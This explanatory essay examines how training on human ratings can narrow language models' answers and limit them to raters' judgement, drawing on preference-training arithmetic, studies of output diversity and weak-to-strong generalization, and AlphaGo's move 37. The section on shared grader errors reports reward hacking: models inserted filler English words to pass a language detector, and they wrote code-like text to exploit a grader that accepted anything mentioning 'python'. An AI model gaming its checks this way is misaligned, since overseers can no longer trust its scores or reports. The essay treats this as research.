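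A penalty for moving away from the reference model softens the effect. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the raters' 51–49 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the split is 60–40, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it is 98–2.

Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on opinions, where a large minority can reasonably disagree, but the arithmetic is the same when the minority is right. Suppose the 40% of raters who understand the problem best know why the ants' collisions don't matter and prefer the shortcut, while the other 60% prefer the textbook solution. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gave both solutions equally often before training gives the shortcut less than 2% of the time afterward.

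The reference model strengthens the preference for the familiar further, because the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by those that come from the raters. Even a perfect reward model doesn't remove this effect. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with two small models, the reference model typically gave one of two sampled answers a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is mostly due to length, since each extra token makes a particular text less probable. If so, the gap is little evidence about unusual methods, because a common method can be written out in countless ways, each extremely improbable.

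They also note that stopping training early can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the training goal is itself skewed. Early stopping is another reason real models should be less extreme than the formulas imply.

### Answers that nobody rates

Raters usually compare answers that the model has written. If a correct solution appears one time in a thousand, there is less than a 1% chance that it will be among nine sampled answers to a problem. Raters will probably never see it, though they might have rated it highly. The reward model then extrapolates its score from quite different answers, which makes the score unreliable.

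Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since the model must write an answer before it can receive a reward for it. At 2 in a million, the unusual answer from the earlier example probably wouldn't appear even in 100,000 attempts at the problem. This would be true even if its reward were excellent, so a bias that makes an answer rare early in training can prevent later ratings from correcting the mistake. (Training on checked results can neglect rare answers in the same way.)

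Developers can get more unusual output from a model by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often works poorly. In the 14 models studied, valid but rare ways to continue a text were mixed with invalid ones far down the probability ranking, so raising the temperature brings in many invalid continuations along with the valid ones. The errors also compound, because a long answer requires a valid choice at every step. Much of this evidence comes from open-ended writing, where a language model judged whether the text was grammatical and made sense. The problem is likely to be at least as bad for an unusual proof, where one invalid step can ruin the argument.

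### Narrowing without biased raters

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective would narrow a model's answers whatever the raters preferred, for two reasons. First, when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward have enormous effects. At $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers about $10^{43}$ times more probable. Second, when two answers have exactly the same reward, training keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, so a correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another correct answer will still be a thousand times rarer at the optimum, however weak the penalty.

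The second point explains why training fails to promote an unusual answer, but not why the answer would become rarer. Its share can even grow. Suppose a reference model gives a familiar correct answer 45% of the time, an unusual correct answer 5%, and wrong answers 50%. If training eliminates the wrong answers and rewards the correct ones equally, the unusual answer's share doubles to 10%. The rewards must favor the familiar answer to turn this gain into a loss.

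Real training may not reach that optimum, though. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model to settle on a few outcomes even when many are comparably good, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability instead. A toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way an unbiased reward can narrow outputs. It rewarded every valid output equally and used a very simple model that chose each symbol based only on the one before it. At $\beta = 0.02$, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average, but they had collapsed onto very few kinds. The model was too simple to produce all the valid outputs and nothing else, and a version that stayed close to the intended variety produced valid outputs only 43% of the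 time. Large language models are far more flexible, so they needn't face such a severe trade-off between validity and variety, but they may face a milder one.

Another explanation is that much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers, before anyone compares answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a model that represents each text as a point in space.

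The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models learned to answer directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preferences | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with checked results | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

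Imitation accounts for most of the lost variety in both cases. The Think models imitated examples from just two other language models, which probably explains their steep drop. Preference training then had little variety left to remove. It removed much more from the Instruct models, whose examples came from a broader mix of sources. The Instruct models began from the Think model's imitation stage, so their smaller loss is a partial recovery. A third group of models, trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, kept 93% of their variety on average.

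These results limit how much raters' biases can explain. In Olmo 3, preference training accounts for at most 4 to 23 points of the loss, and language models wrote or judged many of the preference pairs, so human taste may explain still less. But the order of the stages matters, since a later stage might have removed the same variety if an earlier one hadn't. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that reached different conclusions. One found that variety in stories dropped most steeply during preference training, and another attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to imitation. Which stage removes the most variety seems to depend on the data and the task as well as the method.

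Imitation doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that stories became less varied as models fitted their fine-tuning examples more closely, and that adding more examples made this worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They trained four small models on survey responses and on people's solutions to programming tasks. Some models began with less variety than the human answers and others with more, but further training brought both closer to the human level.

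The two findings are compatible if imitating a narrow set of answers makes a model's own answers less varied, while imitating a broad set can make them more varied. If the examples rarely use unusual methods, the model will learn to use them rarely, even if no rater has rejected one.

A preference for the familiar can then make unusual answers even rarer. Suppose imitation cuts the probability of an unusual answer from 10% to 1%, while raters' tastes still follow the original probabilities. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, training on ratings reduces it further, to about 0.1%. Imitation and the objective can each make a model's answers less varied, but a bias toward typical text also affects *which* of several equally good answers remains likely. To detect this bias in a trained model, researchers would need to show that preference training favors the familiar answer by more than the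 reference model and real differences in quality can explain.

### Are the missing answers correct ones?

A model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct ones, on six tasks where a program can check the result. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained for following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming tasks, and less than 10% for another.

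So correct answers did become more alike, though they didn't vary much to begin with. The base model's correct answers amounted to about 1.7 meaningfully different kinds per problem. For the final Think and Instruct models, the figure was between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the six tasks, though it was above 2 for following instructions about format. These figures measure differences in the meaning of the text, so they may miss a change of method or count a change of wording as a change of method. For the Think models, they also exclude the reasoning written before the final answer, where an unusual method might well appear.

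The narrowing also did not stop models from finding correct answers to the GSM8K problems. Every Olmo 3 model scored between 94 and 97% on pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. Training did make the models much more reliable, with a single answer correct 56% of the time for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. If training removed some unusual correct solutions, the models could still reach the right answer another way on nearly every problem.

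There are small signs of harm elsewhere. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the final Think model solved 87.7% on the first attempt and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to Think's additional samples being near-copies of one another. The difference at 16 attempts is about four problems, and both models had gone through all three stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate what training on ratings removed.

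Lost variety is more harmful when the most familiar answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the Think models lost 79% of the base model's variety. Choosing the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single best guess, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. This happened to the base model too, so training on ratings can't be the whole cause. But a preference for the familiar would do the most harm on questions like these, because sampling more answers and taking a vote only reinforces the mistake.

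## Can a model trained on ratings become better than its raters?

If training strengthens raters' tastes, their judgement may also limit how good the model can get. Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that it usually does. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a model's proposal without seeing its consequences. With that kind of reward, they write, "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". They would rather use signals from the world, such as exam results for training a language tutor or strength measurements for a system that designs materials.

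People can supply such signals too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. The objection applies only to an expert who predicts the taste from the recipe, because the expert is prejudging the result instead of measuring it.

### What the claim assumes

Silver and Sutton first make the claim cautiously, about strategies that raters undervalue, and qualify it with "usually". Later in the essay, they write without qualification that under human-centred training "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

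The bold version doesn't follow from the cautious one. Suppose each answer $y$ has a true quality $q(y)$ and a rating $r(y)$, and training works perfectly, so that the model gives the answer with the highest rating. The quality lost by training on ratings is then

$$\max_y q(y) \;-\; q\big(\arg\max_y r(y)\big)$$

This loss is zero whenever raters rank the best answer first, even if none of them would have thought of it. So the model's limit is what raters can recognize, which may be well beyond what they know or could produce.

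A loss occurs only if three conditions hold, and each can fail. Raters must score the best answer below a worse one, they must do so consistently enough for the mistake to survive averaging over many ratings, and the model must learn the mistake along with the rest of their judgement.

### Recognizing what one could not produce

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method designed partly for behaviors that people can recognize but not demonstrate. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that nobody could easily steer through one by hand. The researchers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

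Comparisons can also help an agent surpass human level. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents using expert play and preferences between clips. The agents became strictly superhuman at two of nine games without using the games' own scores as a reward. This counts against the claim that a model trained on ratings can never become better than its raters, at least for games where a short clip shows how well the agent is playing and the comparisons are accurate.

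A backflip is easy to judge because the clip shows the result, but many unusual answers don't show whether they are right. In Go, for example, a good move may look like a mistake until much later in the game. Judging an answer is also no easier than producing it when both take the same insight. If the shortcut for the ants-on-a-stick puzzle comes without an explanation, the rater has to work out why it is valid, which is the hard part of finding it.

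Raters also seem to get worse at recognizing correct answers as problems get harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of graders that make mistakes. In one, a model that graded without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. New methods would be most valuable on difficult problems, though such problems don't always need unusual methods.

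### Random errors and shared errors

Raters who are often wrong can still be reliable as a group. Suppose 101 people judge an answer independently, and each errs 40% of the time. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose instead that the answer is correct but unusual, and each rater has a 60% chance of rejecting it. By the same calculation, the chance that the majority rejects it is again about 98%. When the individual error rate rises from 40% to 60%, the majority goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, and adding more raters makes the wrong verdict even more likely.

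A reward model averages over raters in a similar way, and reinforcement learning then magnifies the majority's preference, whether right or wrong. When the majority is right, this can make the model better than a typical rater. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and raters prefer the better one 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model favors that answer over the other 88% of the time.

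The raters in these examples make errors independently, which real raters rarely do. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading model judges are worth about two independent votes. If nine independent judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 73% of the time. Two such judges who settled ties with a coin flip would be right 60% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

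Nor can developers find a shared error by studying where raters disagree. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write each supervisor's answer $g_j$ as the truth $f$ plus that supervisor's error $e_j$, and note that

$$g_j = f + e_j = (f + h) + (e_j - h)$$

for any $h$ at all. If every supervisor makes the same mistake, their answers are exactly what they would be if the truth were different and nobody had made it. Disagreements therefore reveal how supervisors' errors differ, but not what the errors have in common. Some answers with known truth are needed for that.

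### What shared errors do in training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately made the grading program give some wrong grades. With an accurate grader, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly slowed this improvement and had little effect on the models' final accuracy.

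Systematic false rejections did little harm. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and kept learning. When it rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Systematic false acceptances did more harm. When the grader accepted anything containing "python", the models learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and their true accuracy fell to almost zero.

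The rejected answers here were unusual only to the grader, and in their format or language rather than their method. Still, the result suggests when rejecting an unusual method would matter. If a familiar method reaches the same answer, the model can switch to it, as it can with three ants. If only the unusual method works, as with forty ants, the grader in effect rejects every correct answer to that kind of problem. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't improve in a domain where the grader always rejects its answers.

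Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that real graders' mistakes do more damage than random ones. In one study, a model scored 72% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training in which the reward was flipped for 40% of questions, against 76% with no errors. In another, training with model judges that were 81% accurate or less made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it. The models and tasks differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a judge that is consistently wrong about a fifth of answers may well be worse than one that is wrong twice as often at random. Real false rejections can also lower a model's final score. In a third study, a model trained with an answer checker that rejected some correct answers ended at 51.8, compared with 54.5 when researchers corrected those rejections.

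### Can a student outgrow a weaker teacher?

Even when raters make consistent mistakes, a capable model might learn what they were trying to reward without learning the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by letting a weak model stand in for human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

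$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the 70% score is half of the way from 60% to 80%, so the share is one half.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering common-sense questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered a near-zero share of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never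 more than 20%.

The last task is what a reward model does, so its result, the weakest, is the most relevant to approval-based training. But the "correct" labels for this task were themselves human preferences. The 10% therefore measures how well a strong model overcomes a small model's errors about what people prefer, not people's own errors about what is correct.

Burns and colleagues found that the students' success depended heavily on whether they could copy their teachers' mistakes. In one experiment on science questions, they compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. When the errors were random, the student was much more accurate than the labels. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the teacher. In an extreme case, they added the weak model's label to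 the end of every question, and the student recovered only about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

A preference for typical text is probably easy for a language model to copy, since developers first train it to predict text. If so, a model may have more trouble outgrowing human raters' bias toward the familiar than outgrowing a small model's errors. In the main experiments, larger students imitated those errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues similarly worry that future models may imitate human judgement much more easily than their students imitated weak teachers. Their partial remedy was an extra training term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions. It didn't help on every task, but with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly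 80%.

Their student models also started with an advantage, because they had already learned from a great deal of competent human writing. Weak labels drew out abilities the models already had, whereas Silver and Sutton are concerned with strategies that nobody has found. A related chess experiment gives less reason for optimism about finding such strategies. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles got better at easy puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before this training, or slightly worse.

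### Labels that are consistently wrong

Later theoretical work mostly supports the view that consistent mistakes are the main obstacle. Li and Cai show that a student inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two hypothetical cases. The student's is 3 when the largest errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they don't. Their proofs cover linear learners, which are far simpler than a language model. Using a different mathematical framework, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the truth, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

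How long the student trains also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's limits mainly to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the weak labels' mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this with chatbot preference data, where students far stronger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), which argues for trusting weak labels selectively, students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels.

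Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with language models in which the answer key contained wrong answers the model had produced, so the errors were ones it was already prone to make. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a correct key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. When given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training. A correction designed for random errors didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

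### Human preferences against the true score

Christiano and colleagues also made an early direct comparison of training on human preferences and training on outcomes. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all with a known score. Some agents learned from the score itself. Others learned instead from people's comparisons of short clips, about 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A third group learned from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score. Including this group separates the effect of human mistakes from the difficulty of learning from comparisons.

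| Task | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks in general | Human preferences came close to the true score | Short clips showed most of what mattered |
| Ant, a walking robot | Human preferences clearly beat the program's | Raters had instructions to favor an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful hint |
| Enduro, a racing game | Human preferences beat the true score | Raters gave credit for any progress toward overtaking, which agents rarely manage by chance |
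| Q*bert, a puzzle game | Agents trained by people never got past the first level | Short clips of the game may be confusing |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Even the program's preferences never matched the true score | Human mistakes can't be the whole cause |

These results show that approval can be a better training signal than the outcome, even when success is measured by the outcome. A score may arrive too rarely to learn from, but a person can reward an agent for getting closer to the goal. In the robot tasks, even 1,400 of the program's comparisons produced slightly better results than the true score, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually leads to a high score later. However, the agents were small, there was only one run for each task that used human feedback, and the researchers supplied the feedback themselves on two of the robot tasks.

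A rater who rewards visible progress would also mark down a strategy that loses ground before it gains any. None of the 15 tasks was chosen to include a winning strategy that raters undervalue, so the experiment doesn't test the cautious version of Silver and Sutton's claim.

No study appears to have trained the same language model on the same tasks with human ratings and with checked results, then examined the correct answers that raters dislike. *Tulu 3*'s comparison on GSM8K used a reward model and covered only one narrow task. The closest recent study is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which compared training on correct labels, crowdsourced human labels, and labels the model generated itself. The tasks were checking solutions to GSM8K problems, answering TruthfulQA questions, and predicting preferences between answers. Training on the model's own labels matched training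 on the correct labels and beat training on the crowdsourced ones.

The crowd's labels therefore didn't bring out abilities the models already had. This is evidence about correct answers on the first two tasks, but the researchers fine-tuned the models on labels and didn't sort the answers by how unusual they were. Better raters may also close the gap. When the researchers trained an assistant with the model's own labels, its average score matched that of an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and coding.

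A model that labels its own data can also prejudge answers. The method searches for the set of labels that is most coherent under the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors and argues that the supervision comes from what the model learned before fine-tuning. Labels would then depend on what is probable under the model instead of what raters find plausible, and a correct answer with low probability might do no better than it would with human raters.

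### A limit that depends on the task

Silver and Sutton describe a real limit, but a model can surpass its raters when they recognize good work they couldn't have done, or when their mistakes vary enough to cancel out. It is most likely to fail to surpass them when they all underrate the best method and no method they approve of works as well. The limit doesn't apply when the goal is the reader's reaction, as with a joke, because whether the reader laughs is the outcome.

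Rewarding outcomes isn't always an option. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a discussion in which the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning can be expected to work well where experiments are fast and almost free. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of steering protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method is suited to settings where mistakes are small. For choosing a ten-year research programme or a treatment whose effects take decades to appear, developers may have only expert judgement to rely on. If experts shared a prejudice against the best idea, it would be especially harmful in these cases, because no result would arrive in time to correct it.

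## What did outcome-rewarded training find in Go that raters would have rejected?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Every game produces a result, so a program can learn from wins and losses without anyone judging its moves. Go also provides the best-known example of the kind of strategy Silver and Sutton have in mind, a strong move that experts at first took for a mistake.

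### How AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo, the program that played this move, learned from human experts' moves as well as from the results of games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its two neural networks. The policy network, which gave every possible move a probability, first learned to predict the experts' moves, and DeepMind then refined it with reinforcement learning. The value network learned from self-play (games the program played against itself) to predict who would win from a given position.

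During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. The search repeatedly picks a move to explore by adding the average value of the positions it has reached through that move to a bonus. In AlphaGo's successor, which selected moves in almost the same way, the bonus for move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant.

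This rule favors familiar moves, but only at first. If one move has a probability of 50%, another has 1 in 10,000, and both look equally good, the rare move's bonus catches up only after the search has tried the common one about 5,000 times. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the choice depends more and more on the positions the move leads to. When raters favor typical text, their preference becomes part of the reward itself, and more searching doesn't shrink it.

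### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which conventional teaching discourages because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side.

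Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, explains in a Google Arts & Culture exhibition that AlphaGo calculated this figure by estimating what a human player would choose. The figure is not a count from real games, and a model's estimates for very rare moves are likely to be rough. Still, the move was unconventional, since it was both improbable under a model of human play and unfamiliar to the people watching.

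One commentator checked his screens in case there had been an error. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, wrote more generally on the day of the game that many commentators suspected errors in several surprising moves that later gave AlphaGo an advantage.

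Opinion changed within hours. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match in English, said after the game that AlphaGo had played dangerous-looking moves and made them work. The same day, Kierulf (2016) explained in *AlphaGo Don't Care* how move 37 made sense of AlphaGo's odd move 15, which professionals usually save for much later. Move 37 helped turn the area around move 15 into 10 points of territory. Lee, who had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, said move 37 changed his mind and that the program was creative.

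Winning a game is weak evidence that any particular move in it was good. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, but he co-founded DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge. A later analysis with KataGo, another strong Go program, is better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

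It is less certain that raters would have rejected the move, because nobody asked a panel of professionals to score it before the game was over, and they might well have disagreed with each other. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread emeraldemon started on the day of the game, one player repeated a rumor that Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, possibly this one. Another thought that Takemiya, a professional known for building territory in the center, would have approved of it.

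People can still find and appreciate a low-probability move. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* records that AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Lee won the game, and players now call the move "God's Touch".

Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of moves like move 37 through self-play, and that with different luck it might never have explored such moves.

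### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is stronger evidence because it never saw a human game. It began with random moves and a single network that gave both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. At each turn, a search used the network to produce better move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program chose its move from these. When the game ended with result $z$ (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), training adjusted the network to reduce

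$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those found by the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The improved network then guided the next round of games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as the self-taught one on human games from an online Go server. They then measured how often each network's most probable move matched the move a professional had played. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the professionals' moves. The self-taught network matched 49.0% after three days of training, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

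The result shows that predicting experts' moves and playing well are different skills. But the human-trained network learned by imitation, and no rater scored its moves. The result is therefore only an analogy for approval-based training, where raters may prefer a move they would never have played.

The self-taught network also matched professionals' moves about half the time, although it hadn't trained on their games. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and only later came to favor previously unknown variations. The larger network was much stronger than the smaller one and matched professional moves slightly more often. The training therefore probably found mostly moves that experts would have approved of, plus some unfamiliar ones.

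The self-taught network may even have been better at predicting who won professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better, but the paper's table shows a lower error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207.

The ratings below come from a tournament among DeepMind's programs. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 75% of the time.

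| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11. Google DeepMind (2017) attributes its strength to no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The result against AlphaGo Lee doesn't show that this was the cause, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a different training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same design and method, but started from human games and relied on some handcrafted features. It was still far stronger than any human player, so starting from human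 games hadn't limited it to human level.

Search also accounts for much of the difference. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by more than 2,000 points, to below that of AlphaGo Fan. Part of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore comes from checking many continuations before each move rather than from outcome-rewarded training.

### Karpathy's thought experiment

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagined training a Go program the way developers train chatbots. People would pick the board they preferred from each pair they were shown, as The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* recounts. About 100,000 of these comparisons would train a reward model, and reinforcement learning would then steer the program toward boards that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy calls such a reward model a "vibe check". In the passage that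 Willison (2024) excerpts, he objects that using one for language models rewards what looks good to people instead of what solves the problem, and that a language model soon learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Both complaints probably apply to Go. AlphaGo's value network judges unfinished games too, so doing that doesn't by itself make a reward model bad. But the value network learned from who won, and new games kept correcting it. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million game results, 49 times as many as Karpathy's comparisons, from the kinds of positions the program was reaching at the time.

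The raters' preferences would also depend heavily on when they looked. If they compared boards immediately after move 37, many might prefer the board with a conventional move. A hundred moves later, when the stone had become useful, they would probably prefer AlphaGo's position. If they looked only at finished games, they could count the territory, and their approval would match the outcome. The later they looked, the more their approval would reflect the result rather than their prior beliefs about good moves.

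The training objective used for chatbots gives a rough idea of the harm if raters judged move 37 early. Suppose the reference model plays the move one time in 10,000, and the penalty for departing from that model has strength $\beta = 0.1$. For the trained model to play move 37 half the time, raters would have to prefer it to the conventional alternatives about 72% of the time. If they instead preferred the conventional moves 60% of the time, training would reduce the frequency of move 37 to about 2 in a million.

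Nobody appears to have run this training at scale, so Karpathy's conclusion is an inference. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2015) tried something fairly similar with chess in *On Learning from Game Annotations*. They turned experts' comments on published games into preferences between moves and positions, and used these to train a function that evaluates positions. The function learned from the comments but played somewhat worse than the chess program's original one. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that this was because experts comment only on interesting positions, which makes it hard to learn basics such as the value of having more pieces. If so, the weaker play was due more to what the experts left out than to bias in their comments.

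Training on human feedback can produce superhuman play, as it did in the Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained. A Go program trained on professionals' comparisons might also become very strong, especially with search, and still miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37.

Raters' tastes can also change. Professionals have trained heavily with Go programs since 2017, and a panel today would probably judge a fifth-line shoulder hit differently than a 2016 panel would have. People have also narrowed the gap in strength a little. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, beat KataGo 2–1 with a handicap worth roughly one extra move.

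### Why Go suits outcome rewards

Go has an exact reward if the scoring rules are chosen carefully. Under the rules that people use, the result is unclear if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries between their territories, so DeepMind trained with different rules, under which a program can score any final position.

AlphaGo Zero could also repeat games quickly. It spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in training and played 29 million games in its 40-day run. Bad moves did no harm, so the program could begin by playing at random. Later in training, DeepMind still mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any move and could then reject the bad ones.

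These conditions also made it possible to measure false rejections. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games that looked lost, judging them before the result was known. DeepMind turned resignation off in 10% of games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won. DeepMind then set the resignation threshold to keep that rate below 5%. Researchers could check raters' judgements the same way when the result eventually becomes known.

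Even with an exact reward, a program learns only about situations that come up in training. *Adversarial policies in Go* analyzes a game in which an opponent trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses played poor moves from the start. By the ninth move, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. It then lost to a trap that, according to the analysis, a human would easily have seen and avoided. A human rater could have corrected this error, which KataGo still made after millions of games of self-play.

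### Games that depend on other people

Go has two players, and one wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent also holds up against a human, whatever their habits. A program can therefore ignore human conventions without doing worse, which it can't do in games that need cooperation.

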